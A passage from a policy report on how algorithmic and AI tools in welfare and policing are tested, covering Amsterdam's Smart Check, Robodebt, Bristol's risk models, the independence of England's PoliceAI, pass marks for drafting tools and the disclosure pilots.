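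Published accounts also disagree on how the pilot worked. According to Braun and colleagues, a person examined every application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old selection process, which left the city unable to compare the two. The Algorithm Register may reconcile these accounts. It says staff handled every application after the model had labelled it and could overrule the label. Decisions by staff who can see the label do not provide an independent comparison, because the label may influence them.

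Rutger Groot Wassink, the city politician responsible for welfare, ended the pilot in November 2023 and told the council that he could not easily have justified continuing with such a biased model. The city went back to caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured but not corrected. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people. Smart Check, however, failed to meet a lower standard, the city's own goal of doing better than its caseworkers.

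Some critics would have rejected the model even if it had passed its pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, questioned whether a government may use data on people's past behaviour to judge what they will do next, a question that a pilot cannot settle.

### Robodebt and the comparison nobody made

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax records often showed only what an employer had paid over a whole year. From 2015 to 2019, the government's Robodebt scheme compared these records with the income people had reported while on benefits. When someone did not supply payslips to explain a difference, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and charged the person for any apparent overpayment.

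Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her income for the year is $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight.

| | Her real income | Her averaged income |
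|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $300 |
| Benefit she received each fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,600 |

Although its arithmetic is correct, the system bills her for $2,600 she does not owe because it assumes she earned the same amount every fortnight. That assumption is often false for people who need benefits because their work is irregular or has ended.

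Before the scheme, government staff examined about 20,000 income discrepancies a year and could ask employers for payslips. They sometimes averaged income, usually when they had no better evidence. The automated system removed most of this work and at its peak sent about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier.

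The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned officials in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that reached Cabinet left out both the averaging and the need for new legislation. In 2018, an outside law firm advised that the method was unlawful, but the department left that advice in draft. The commission criticised the scheme's rushed start and the lack of thought about how it would affect recipients.

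When the Commonwealth Ombudsman asked in 2017 how many debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme were likely to be too high, officials had not modelled it. They could have done so cheaply, because staff had already settled thousands of cases with real payslips. Testing the method on a few hundred of those cases would have shown how often averaging annual income across fortnights produced a false debt, and how large the debt was. The scheme would still have been unlawful, because the law required income for each fortnight, but it would have been difficult to launch after officials saw the results. Instead, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment on the class action settlement.

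### A test in Bristol that rewarded every flag

Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police formed a joint data team, Insight Bristol, in 2015. Its Think Family Database combines about 35 sets of records on some 55,000 families, including police reports, school absences and benefit claims. The team used these records to score children's risk of sexual exploitation, criminal exploitation and leaving school without work or further study. The first two models were shut down in May 2023, after the council judged them "not fit for operational use", according to The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn’t safeguarding* (2026).

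The sexual exploitation model flagged children who resembled a group already receiving help from the charity Barnardo's. It used more than 90 facts about each child and family, and links to other people in the same police records. Insight Bristol (2019) described the test in an application for a policing award. The team tested the model on the same group it had learned from, and the model flagged 94% of them. Of everyone the model flagged, 69% belonged to the group. The team counted the other 31% as people whose risk had gone unnoticed.

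Because the model had trained on these children, the 94% is a poor guide to how many other victims it would find. The team's treatment of the 31% is a more serious fault, because they counted a flag outside the group in the model's favour whether or not the child was at risk. If the group had 1,000 children, there would have been about 420 such flags, and the application describes no check on how many were correct.

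By 2021, the council was claiming a precision of about 80%. Hurfurt (2021), in *How a police and council database is predicting if your child*, calculated that about 90 of the 450 children then flagged for sexual exploitation might be false alarms. But exploitation is often hidden, so some of these children may have been victims nobody had identified. Bristol City Council's *How your data is used in modelling* acknowledges that the council did not have a clearly defined group of known victims of criminal exploitation. The model for criminal exploitation simply added up risk factors in police data. Without confirmed cases, testers could not have calculated its precision or recall.

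A correct flag may be of no use if staff already know about the person. Gary Davies, who led Insight Bristol, told Wilding and Burgess that social workers already knew most of the children with the highest scores (*Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*). A more useful test would have counted the victims whom the model flagged before anyone else noticed them.

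### How the Bristol models got worse

The police later stopped using the council's data because they wanted one model for all five council areas in the region and could not get matching data from the others. They kept their own crime records but lost the information on school and family life. This was in effect a new model, and staff soon noticed that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars and that some girls they knew to be at risk did not appear at all. One worker had carefully checked the 30 names on each list but mostly gave up because it took too long.

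In 2023, the non-profit Social Finance reviewed the work for Bristol and for Somerset Council, which was planning a similar system. It found the database useful for child protection but called the risk models its "weakest element". The reviewers wanted to test the models but could not, because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Neither Bristol City Council nor the police appears to have kept a record of why the models were shut down. The council's summary of the review, in *Insight Bristol*, lists the database's benefits but leaves out the criticism of the models.

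Davies says the harm was minimal because his staff did not rely on the scores. But in 2019 his team told the award judges that risk scores had played a "key role" in getting support to families, with 243 cases going to key workers in 2017–18. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* reports that safeguarding staff in schools could also see the scores. Without better records, neither the council nor the families can find out which children the scores affected.

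The police still score people for their risk of offending. WIRED magazine asked the auditing firm Eticas to review more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of the force's models. Eticas found most had low precision. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten flags from a model that predicted burglars were correct. The force says it never deployed that model and that an automated audit had kept scoring an old file.

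Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025) reports recent accuracy of 99.2%, precision of 75.5% and recall of 33.9% for the main reoffending model. These figures imply that only about 1% of the people scored went on to reoffend, so the high accuracy means little, because a model that flagged no one would also be about 99% accurate. For every 100,000 people scored, the model would correctly flag roughly 330 reoffenders, miss about 645 and wrongly flag about 107 other people.

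The published figures are also inconsistent. The force reports a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.71 for the model. This measure, which takes account of all four kinds of right and wrong answer, can never exceed the square root of precision times recall, which here is about 0.51, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong or come from a different test. Another model, which predicts whether adults will commit further violence, has a reported precision of 98.5% and a recall of 99.6%. Human behaviour is rarely so predictable, so a tester should check whether information about the outcome leaked into the data the model used.

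An outside reviewer could have spotted these problems quickly. Avon and Somerset Police's *Data science* describes an ethics group that reviews every product, but a spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group had never met, because no potential ethical issue had come up with any model. The force now says it is looking for an independent party to review its models.

### The people nobody investigated

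Old case files contain outcomes only for people whom someone chose to investigate. Amsterdam's training data recorded errors that investigators found in flagged applications, but not how many errors were in the applications that caseworkers had passed without investigation. A model trained on such data may learn to predict whom caseworkers suspected rather than who made mistakes. If testers then score it against the same records, repeating the caseworkers' choices raises its score.

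This gap affects some measures more than others. Testers can calculate both precision and the share of all applicants wrongly flagged if they know the truth about the people the model flagged, but to calculate recall they also need to know whom it missed. The Amsterdam tests counted an unflagged application as correct if the caseworker had also seen no need to investigate it, even if both the model and the caseworker had missed an error.

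When police or social workers act on a risk score, they can change the outcome it is supposed to predict. If officers watch someone more closely because of a high score, they are more likely to catch that person offending, which makes the score look accurate. But a social worker who acts on a correct warning about a child may prevent the exploitation, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. A shadow test avoids both effects because nobody acts on the scores.

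The most direct way to find missed cases is to investigate a random sample of the people the model did not flag. Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications and the model flags 500, of which 250 contain a serious error. Investigators then check 400 of the other 9,500 at random and find eight serious errors, a rate of 2%. That suggests about 190 missed errors among the 9,500, so the model found 250 out of 440, a recall of 57%. With only eight errors in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be between about 40% and 75%. The city would have to check roughly four times as many applications to halve that range.

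In this example, the city would investigate 392 people who had done nothing wrong and whom nobody had reason to suspect. It could reduce the burden on them by using records it already holds, ruling out home visits and paying benefits while it checks. But a lighter check finds fewer errors, which would make the model's recall look better than it is. The city could instead check more of the applications that scored just below the threshold, where missed errors are probably most common, and fewer of the rest. It would then have to weight the results so that each group counted in proportion to its real size.

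One advantage of random checks for the people who undergo them is that everyone has the same chance of selection. They also give the next version of the model some training data that does not depend on past suspicion. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, used random samples from 2014 and 2017 when it examined how the national student finance agency chose students for checks on their grants.

Random investigations of families for signs of child exploitation would be much harder to justify. Social workers would frighten hundreds of children and parents and could still miss the abuse, since many victims hide it or don't regard themselves as victims. A less intrusive test would look up the scores that known victims had before anyone knew about the abuse. The agency would need to have kept every old score and each version of the model, which Bristol did not do. Even then, the test would include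 only the victims whom somebody eventually noticed, so it could show that a model had missed children but not how many.

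## Who should run the test, and what makes a tester independent?

Insight Bristol tested its own model and counted unexplained flags as successes. Amsterdam also tested its own model, but dropped it when the results were bad. An agency can therefore run an honest test of its own tool. But outsiders cannot tell whether a result is honest or flattering unless they know who ran the test, on what terms and with which cases.

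### What each tester can see and what it stands to gain

No candidate has full access, the right skills and nothing riding on the result.

| Tester | What it can see | What it knows | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The software and its settings, but few real cases | How the product works | Sales |
| Adopting force | Its own case files and staff | Police work and local conditions | Saved time, and proof that it bought well |
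| University | Whatever the force agrees to share | Research methods | Publications, grants and future access |
| National measurement laboratory | The software and standard test data | Measurement | Fees and repeat commissions |
| Central police body | Products from many vendors and material from many forces | Police work and the range of tools | Successful national rollouts |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | The law and its own standards | Little from a rollout, but blame for approving a bad tool |

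A vendor knows its product best but also has the most reason to overstate how well it works. JUSTICE's *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing* (2025) mentions a gunshot detector with a claimed accuracy of 97%, which an independent review put at 14%. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since police can arrive too late to find any trace of a real shot. But a gap that wide should make a buyer ask how the vendor calculated its figure.

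A much simpler check would have exposed the problem in Utah. The state signed a $20.7 million contract for a crime-detection system called Banjo, and auditors later found that it lacked the advertised AI, according to The Justice Gap's *Charity urges reform to curb police 'AI wild west'*.

A police force has the real cases, and officers who know what a good statement looks like, but it may have nobody who understands the software. Statewatch quotes William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras for the government, as saying forces are buying powerful technology "without fully understanding the capabilities". His office found no evidence that forces followed the national model for deciding what to buy. The College of Policing warns that a force may be unable to correct a bias it finds in an off-the-shelf product, because it has no access to the code.

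Academics know how to design a fair comparison, but a force they embarrass may not give them access next time. They can also pick up a one-sided view of police work. Mustafa and Husain took advice from a police partner when they tested AI on police video, and they acknowledge that they involved no defence lawyers, civil liberties experts or people from affected communities. They add that testing models for the police can lend those models legitimacy.

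A national laboratory has many other customers, so it should depend less on any one police contract. However, its standard methods are better suited to testing face recognition than tools that process witness statements. A regulator, unlike a vendor, is probably biased against approving a tool, because people blame regulators for approving a dangerous tool but seldom for delaying a useful one.

### Five things an outsider can check

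An agency can call almost any tester independent, so the label is more meaningful if outsiders can find out who pays for the test, who picks the cases, who holds the data, who can publish the results and who can stop the rollout. Contracts and project records should include this information.

The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* lists several public sources of funding for an independent evaluation. It also suggests that forces ask the supplier to pay, arguing that a good evaluation would make the product more attractive to other forces. That argument works only on suppliers who expect a good result. There is still a fair case for charging suppliers, since they profit from the sale and a small force may have no research budget. Supplier funding threatens the tester's independence least if the supplier pays a third party before the test begins and has no say in who runs it.

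Whoever picks the cases can decide the result without falsifying anything. In Hertfordshire, the police force's evaluation team chose which officers the Open University researchers interviewed. The National Physical Laboratory avoided this problem by using photographs of volunteers, but these were much better than most pictures in real investigations. A tester who wants both independence and realism has to draw the sample from the force's complete list of cases.

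Whoever holds the data can limit what the tester finds out. Hertfordshire supplied its time figures only as summaries, which ruled out some statistical tests. The tester needs the record for each case and the right to go back to it when a result looks odd.

The facial recognition tests fell short on publication. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID* lists the National Police Chiefs' Council among the bodies that commissioned the test of the national face search. Police chiefs knew about the bias for more than a year before the public did. A contract could set the publication date before anyone knows the result. The College of Policing asks forces to send it every evaluation, whatever the outcome, which would help if forces complied.

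The chief constable decides whether to stop a rollout, and under the College's guidance does so by weighing the risks that the tests revealed against the benefits. This makes some sense, because the chief is accountable for the force and knows what it would lose without the tool. But the chief may also have approved the purchase and announced it to the local press. A tester could be independent without a veto if a chief who overrode a failed test had to publish the reasons, and if someone outside the force could order a halt.

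The College's guidance is also weakest before deployment, when outside testing would matter most. At that stage, the College asks forces only to consider whether a tool is complex or risky enough to need independent expertise. Its firmest advice is that a candidate for national rollout will "almost certainly" need independent evaluation, but this appears in guidance on testing a tool after the force has decided to extend it. By then the force has signed contracts and trained staff, so a bad result is much harder to accept.

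### PoliceAI's two jobs

PoliceAI will probably have better access to tools and police data than any other tester in the country, but it is also responsible for getting those tools into use. According to the *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* factsheet, its AI Lab will tune models as well as test and "assure" them, and a second team will give forces money to adopt what the Lab has approved. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* presents the merger of development, evaluation and rollout as a way to streamline all three. The same engineers could improve a tool, such as a summariser, and then test it.

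Pressure also comes from the Home Office, which sets PoliceAI's objectives each year through a grant agreement, in line with the Home Secretary's priorities. The centre's director answers to the College's chief executive and board, who answer to the Home Secretary. PoliceAI's first-year task is to "accelerate delivery" of several kinds of tool, and at its launch the policing minister said it would free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers. If the Lab found that a drafting tool saved no time, as researchers did in New Hampshire, it would contradict its funder.

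Andy Marsh, the College's chief executive, wants PoliceAI to test tools rigorously "and then spread them like wildfire", as quoted by Statewatch. He is right to put testing first, but a rigorous test must sometimes lead to a tool being rejected. The College writes the standards, hosts PoliceAI and, according to its *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing*, is evaluating such assistants with a consultancy and two forces. The technology trade body techUK says in *A new chapter for AI in policing* that it is also working closely with PoliceAI so that industry's views are heard "early and consistently". Defence lawyers would need similar access if the Lab is to learn about errors that don't trouble suppliers.

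The arrangement has advantages. An engineer who finds a fault can fix it the same week, and one national team can hire specialists whom 43 forces could not each afford. The government has told PoliceAI not to sell its products and to build new models only in exceptional cases, so it has less at stake than a vendor.

These are good reasons to let PoliceAI run the early tests, which are meant to find and fix faults, but not the final one. In *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, ministers said the promised independent tests would build on those for live facial recognition, but they did not name the tester or say whether it could publish without permission. The Home Office could remove most of the conflict by giving the final test to a body outside the College, with its own budget and a fixed publication date.

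### Rival proposals

In December 2025 Alex Murray, then the NPCC's lead on AI and now PoliceAI's interim director, backed JUSTICE's call for a new central body. JUSTICE wanted that body to set mandatory technical standards, help forces test tools against them and make sure the standards applied to what forces bought. A citizens' panel would give the public a say, and approved products would carry a Kitemark, a British quality mark. PoliceAI is a central body and provides some of the help with testing, but it lacks the legal powers and the independence that JUSTICE had in mind.

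JUSTICE's own design has a milder version of PoliceAI's problem, because a body that has helped a force test a tool may hesitate to fail it. Separate teams for advice and enforcement would reduce the risk.

Liberty goes further on the power to stop an AI system. It wants mandatory independent testing before police use any AI system on communities, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a ban on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory. A well-funded regulator would enforce all of this. Liberty's petition does not specify who would do the testing. The public may well support the idea. CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based on the views of more than 10,000 people, reports a need for independent oversight of all deployments. CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, is also helping PoliceAI build its public register.

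The Northumbria researchers' mapping report makes 26 recommendations, including that independent national evaluation cover more than facial recognition, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026). In response to the government's biometrics consultation, PROBabLE Futures (2026) also proposed sorting police uses of these technologies into low, medium and high risk. A high-risk use would need a regulator's permission in advance and technology that was already certified. Sorting uses this way would spare a force months of paperwork over a minor tool. The scheme would work for language models only if each certificate applied to one version and lapsed when the supplier replaced that version.

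*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) proposes a single independent body to gather evidence on general-purpose AI in policing and decide when there is enough. According to the paper, the body would need enforcement powers, because otherwise its conditions would only be recommendations, and forces under pressure could get around them one by one. Because the body would be judging evidence it had gathered itself, the paper proposes that it publish its methods, findings and reasoning in enough detail for researchers, journalists and police experts to challenge them.

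The United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and about three-quarters have fewer than 25 officers. Even New York's police department has little reason to bear the full cost of a test that would mostly benefit other agencies. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would therefore give the work to the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the federal Justice Department. Universities would develop the test methods. The institute's staff would use them to test every new AI product for writing police reports, and every major update, and would send the results to all agencies. The federal government already tests facial recognition products this way. Every agency would be free to ignore the institute's results.

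Such a list would greatly help a police chief who has no technical staff. A chief could still rely on the vendor's figures, but would have to justify that choice in court or to the city council. There is less reason to keep the list advisory in England and Wales, where the Home Office funds national tools and can propose legislation.

### The case against outsiders

Outside tests cost money and take time, and the software may change before the report appears. The Open University's evaluation described the first version of Hertfordshire's tool when the second was ready for testing. Delay can also hurt people who will never know that it did. If a tool would help detectives find an abused child sooner, each extra month of testing could prolong the abuse.

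Sensitive data is another obstacle. Each outsider who reads a rape victim's interview adds to the intrusion and the risk of a leak, and vetting takes time. Outsiders may also misjudge what they read. Participants in the workshop that Ogbonna and colleagues describe stressed that experienced officers rely on local knowledge that is hard to write down. A linguist might treat a misspelled nickname as trivial when a local detective would recognise it as a drug dealer's.

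The Federation of American Scientists wants universities involved, but it objects that academics, who do well when a problem needs a new method, tend to do worse when the work depends on the trust of the police or when consistent accuracy matters more than invention. Few academics would want to do the important work of testing the fortieth report-writing product in exactly the same way as the first.

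These objections justify matching the test to the risk. A force could run its own test of a tool that blurs faces in video, for example, and publish the results. But the objections do not explain why forces skip tests that would be cheap and easy. UK forces already use software that matches a photograph of a knife to items in a catalogue, and an analyst confirms the top match. This software would be easy to test because each photograph has a factually correct answer and the images are far less sensitive than a victim's interview. Yet Mustafa and Husain report that nobody has measured its accuracy in the field.

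### Outsiders bring the test, the force brings the data

Participants at the November 2025 workshop discussed who should evaluate AI tools and insisted on using data from real police systems. To keep the evaluation independent while using real data, outsiders could supply the test and the police force could supply the data.

The outside team writes the scoring rules, sets the pass marks and provides any software needed for the comparison. The force gives the team a list of case numbers without names, and the team draws a random sample. Force staff run the locked tool inside the force's own systems. Officers from another force, who know police work but have no stake in the purchase, grade the errors without knowing which version came from the machine. Only the scores leave the building. A few vetted members of the outside team then visit to regrade some of the cases.

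This addresses much of the worry about privacy and most of the worry about limited knowledge. But the force can still greatly influence the result by failing to produce files. Suppose the team draws 300 cases and the force cannot supply 30 of them. If the tool makes a serious error in six of the other 270, its error rate appears to be 2.2%. If one in five of the missing cases also had a serious error, the true figure would be 12 in 300, or 4%. Some files will be missing for innocent reasons, such as a pending appeal. The force should have to log a reason for each missing file, and the report should show the worst result the missing cases could have produced.

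### Can one national test replace local ones?

A national test would provide stronger statistical evidence than separate tests by each force. If each of the 43 forces checked 70 statements and found no serious errors, each could rule out only an error rate above about 4%. Together they would have checked 3,010 statements and could rule out an average rate above about 0.1%. A national test could also collect enough interviews conducted through interpreters, or with children, to support useful conclusions about them.

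But the pooled figure is an average, and a serious problem at one force with poor microphones could barely change it. Corsight's facial recognition software did much worse in Chelmsford than in the laboratory's test, which supports the College of Policing's rule that each force test tools on its own data. A sensible approach is to use the national test to decide whether the software is good enough for any force, and a short local test to find out whether a particular force's equipment, accents and working habits make it perform worse.

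Local results can be combined only if forces use the same version and scoring rules, and if somebody collects the reports. At present the results are not combined. The Society of Evidence Based Policing's *Beyond Responsible AI* uses live facial recognition as the fairest example, because no AI tool in English and Welsh policing has had more scrutiny. A search turned up separate evaluations from different forces and universities, going back to 2018. The article argues that police need a register to make such work easy to find, and then someone to combine the findings.

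Central government departments have had to publish details of their algorithms since December 2024, but police forces are not required to, and only two force records had appeared as of 2025, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*. PoliceAI's register should improve on that. The Home Office "expects" chief constables to complete it, but also expects the disclosure rules to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, which could keep some details secret.

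### What a local panel can do

The College of Policing's *Governance* (2025) strongly encourages an independent ethics committee for high-risk tools. The office of the local police and crime commissioner, an elected official who sets the force's budget and holds its chief constable to account, should convene it. In August 2026, the Cambridgeshire Police and Crime Commissioner invited specialists in data science, law, ethics and safeguarding to join the county's first such panel, alongside people who could speak for the community. The panel will advise the force, and the commissioner's office will record its feedback and follow up any actions. Similar groups were already working elsewhere when Elworthy (2026) reported on the plans on 15 November in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*.

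A panel like this can ask why the force wants a tool, who might suffer from its mistakes and whether a cheaper method would do. These questions are most useful before the force has spent its money. The panel can also notice when a report gives accuracy but no recall. West Midlands has had a committee since 2019, which has met at least quarterly and advised on everything from early ideas to tools ready for use, according to *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024). "I actually had my eyes opened," one officer told the researchers, according to Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible*.

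A panel cannot measure an error rate through discussion alone. The Bedfordshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Terms of Reference* provide for quarterly meetings, and a supplier could update its model several times between meetings. Bedfordshire's facial recognition checklist includes a threshold of 0.64. Members can confirm that setting, but they can't learn from it how many wanted people the cameras miss.

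Bedfordshire's panel must give its views before any deployment, and the chief constable is expected to take them into account, but the panel cannot stop a deployment. Members of its facial recognition group must also sign non-disclosure agreements, which may help them see confidential documents but could prevent them from publishing an alarming one. The members are volunteers, so nobody can reasonably expect them to spend weeks grading transcripts.

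A panel's best contribution may be to refuse to give an opinion until it has seen an independent test report and knows who paid for the test and who picked the cases. The panel would need no new powers to do this, but its members would have to be willing to be unpopular. However, the government plans to abolish police and crime commissioners, and this scrutiny will end with them unless their successors take over the panels.

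## What result should permit a tool to be scaled?

Even after an honest, independent test, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough for wider use. Police leaders in England and Wales have offered two very different standards. In summer 2026 Alex Murray, PoliceAI's interim director, said that technology in the criminal justice system must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". The College of Policing tells forces to look for consistency with a person doing the same task and says they are "not looking for perfection". A drafting tool could easily meet only one of these standards.

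### "Beyond reasonable doubt" as an error rate

In court, Murray's phrase describes how certain a jury must be of a defendant's guilt after hearing all the evidence. Judges in England and Wales now usually tell jurors that they must be "sure", without giving a percentage. Jurors can become sure by combining several pieces of evidence that each have weaknesses. No single exhibit has to meet the standard, so the standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy for a transcript or a statement.

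The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a juror should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. An accuracy of 91% would be very poor for software. Suppose a witness statement contains 50 facts and a tool gets each one right 91% of the time. If the errors are independent, fewer than one statement in 100 will be entirely correct. At 99% per fact, about 61% of statements will be entirely correct, and at 99.9%, about 95%.

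Whoever sets a pass mark therefore has to specify whether it applies to words, facts, statements or whole cases, which errors count, and whether testers look for them before or after an officer corrects the draft. The table applies four possible marks to a force that drafts 50,000 statements a year. The 4% error rate for staff is invented, and the last column assumes that the force wants 95% confidence.

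| Highest permitted rate of serious errors | Statements affected each year | Test cases needed, if none has a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (from Blackstone's ratio) | 4,500 | 32 |
| 4% (as good as staff) | 2,000 | 74 |
| 1% | 500 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 50 | About 3,000 |

Murray probably did not mean that a tool must never make a mistake. In *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said that AI "will never have a zero-error rate" and that models will always hallucinate. The phrase is more useful as a warning about the stakes than as a test that a supplier could pass.

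### As good as a person

Testers can measure the College's standard, and it does not reject a tool for mistakes that officers already make. But the standard depends on which officers the testers choose for comparison. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) accepts that the lists of evidence that police prepare for prosecutors vary significantly in quality between forces. A tool that matches the weakest force would lower the quality of work in the best one, so the benchmark for a national rollout should be the work of a good force.

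Showing that a tool is as good as staff also takes many cases. Suppose testers check 100 statements by officers and 100 by the tool, and find four serious errors in each set. The tool could still be making about five more serious errors per 100 statements than the officers. To have a good chance of ruling out a gap of more than two per 100, testers would need about 1,200 statements from each. Few forces could check that many alone, but ten could share the work.

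A tool with the same average error rate as staff can still create a new risk, because a fault in one language model can appear in every force that uses it, whereas individual officers make different mistakes. Jones said at the launch that most AI products rely on the same few underlying models, so PoliceAI would check those models once for everyone. This saves money, but any fault PoliceAI misses could spread nationally, which is a good reason to require a national tool to do better than staff.

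### Why the standard should depend on the harm

One pass mark cannot suit every tool, because the acceptable rate of serious errors depends on how much time the tool saves and how long those errors take to put right. If each use saves *b* hours and each extra serious error takes *h* hours to put right, the tool is worth using only if it adds fewer than *b*/*h* serious errors per use. For a tool that saves half an hour, the limit is 5% if a typical serious error takes ten hours to put right and 0.1% if it takes 500. Some harms, such as sending an innocent person to prison, cannot sensibly be measured in officers' hours, so a force needs a separate and much stricter limit for errors that could lead to them.

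The limit should also depend on whether anyone is likely to notice the error. If a video search finds a suspect's car, an officer can confirm it within a minute by watching the clip, but if it finds nothing, the officer can check only by watching all the footage. A force could therefore accept modest recall when it uses the tool to find leads, but should require much higher recall before anyone treats an empty result as proof that the car was not there.

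According to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, Murray sees significant potential in using AI to analyse security footage, process large volumes of digital evidence and help officers review distressing child abuse material. The risks of these uses are supposedly easier to manage than those of court statements. That view is reasonable when AI is used to find leads, but digital evidence also includes material that could clear a defendant.

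### The pause on court statements

IBTimes UK, citing the Financial Times, reports that several forces had begun using commercial AI tools for court statements and other criminal justice work before anyone had fully assessed them. Murray, who said "We need to slow it down a bit," told forces to pause and had personally intervened to stop some rollouts.

West Midlands Police used Microsoft's Copilot while preparing material on a proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans, and it described disorder at an earlier match that never took place. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) also describes an investigation in Derbyshire, where a detective allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review, although nobody has been charged. The allegation concerns misuse rather than a tool's error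 rate, but the reviews show how much work can follow when doubtful text gets into case files.

The pause shows that PoliceAI is willing to say no, at least to tools that forces have adopted on their own. IBTimes UK calls the pause an order, but chief constables remain responsible for the tools their forces use. Neither article names the forces or the products, or gives the result that would end the pause. A supplier would need to know that result to fix its product, and without a required result a force could declare its own assessment good enough.

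### The disclosure pilots

PoliceAI's pilots of digital evidence tools, in up to ten forces, are now the most important test of staged expansion. Some of these tools will help with disclosure, the prosecution's duty to give the defence any material that might weaken the prosecution's case or help the defence. Prosecutors decide what to inspect by reading schedules, in which police describe the relevant material they do not plan to use as evidence. If an AI summary of a phone download leaves out a message that supports an alibi, the prosecutor may never open the file, and the defence may never learn that the message exists.

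The pilots therefore need to measure omissions as well as speed. Experienced disclosure lawyers could read a random sample of the original material, without seeing the AI summaries, and mark what the defence should receive. Two groups of other prosecutors could then work from schedules, one group using those written by the tool and the other using those written by an officer. The testers would count how much of the marked material each group asked to inspect.

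Jones promised "high-quality technical assessments" of how well the AI performs, but the government does not appear to have named an evaluator or published a pass mark for the pilots. In July 2026 the Home Office asked a new forum to agree on how to measure accuracy, security and value for money. One part of the forum will include judges and defence representatives. The forum's first step was to identify existing groups doing similar work, so the pilots could begin before it had agreed on any measures.

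Official descriptions of what happens next also differ. In June, the government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* announced the 2027 rollout without conditions. In July, the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* said only that the summarising tools would be piloted "with a view to" national use. The full policy document published with it promises to validate AI-assisted schedules in operational conditions before any wider adoption. Sir Brian Leveson, who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, had recommended using AI summaries in schedules only after successful pilots and a positive evaluation.

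The July wording leaves more room for a negative result, but the timetable gives the government little time to respond to one. If the pilots run until the financial year ends in March 2027, the government will have nine months to analyse the results, fix any faults and train more than 30 other forces. Forces have taken longer than that to adopt simpler software. The Home Office began helping them adopt AI redaction tools in 2024 and had supported 26 of the 43 by June 2026.

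Some of the most serious failures may also appear too late to affect the national rollout. The defence often discovers missing material while preparing for trial, and because of long delays in the Crown Court, a case from the pilots may not reach trial until after the rollout. An absence of complaints by March 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the pilots had avoided such failures.

The same policy document says any expansion of a different AI tool, which summarises cases for the courts, depends on the evaluation. The government could make the same commitment for the police pilots and state publicly what result would stop them. The Home Affairs Committee is taking written evidence on police technology until 3 February 2027, so MPs still have time to ask for this before the pilots end.

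### Measuring whether a tool helps

An accurate tool may still fail to improve police work, as the randomised trial of AI-drafted reports in New Hampshire suggested. The College of Policing calls randomised trials the most robust way to measure a tool's impact.

A trial's precision depends heavily on whether it randomises whole forces or individual officers. Suppose ten forces with 500 cases each take part, and five are randomly chosen to get the tool. If differences between forces account for just 5% of the variation in how long cases take, those 5,000 cases provide about as much information as 190 independent ones. Randomising officers within each force would avoid most of this loss, although officers with the tool might share its output with colleagues who don't have it.

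When a randomised trial isn't possible, the College suggests comparing two groups before and after one of them gets the tool, a method called difference-in-differences. The table gives an invented example using the average time needed to prepare a disclosure schedule.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces with the tool | 10 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours less |
| Forces without it | 12 hours | 10 hours | 2 hours less |
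| Estimated effect of the tool | | | 2 hours less |

A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the tool with four hours. Evaluations of the disclosure pilots could make the same error, because the government is also changing the rules to make clear that officers need not review every item by hand. Police and prosecutors in Merseyside and Cheshire have already reported saving time through a simpler disclosure process. Comparing changes in groups with and without the tool works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it, which is doubtful if the most enthusiastic forces volunteer for the pilots.

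The College of Policing also advises forces to track what staff do with the time they save, by asking them to log their hours or by interviewing them. Ministers expect PoliceAI to provide the equivalent of 3,000 extra officers by 2028, or six million hours a year. Spread over the roughly 145,000 officers in England and Wales, that is about 11 minutes a shift. An officer may use those minutes to answer an email or finish on time, which is worthwhile but does not put more officers on patrol.

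### Results that have not appeared

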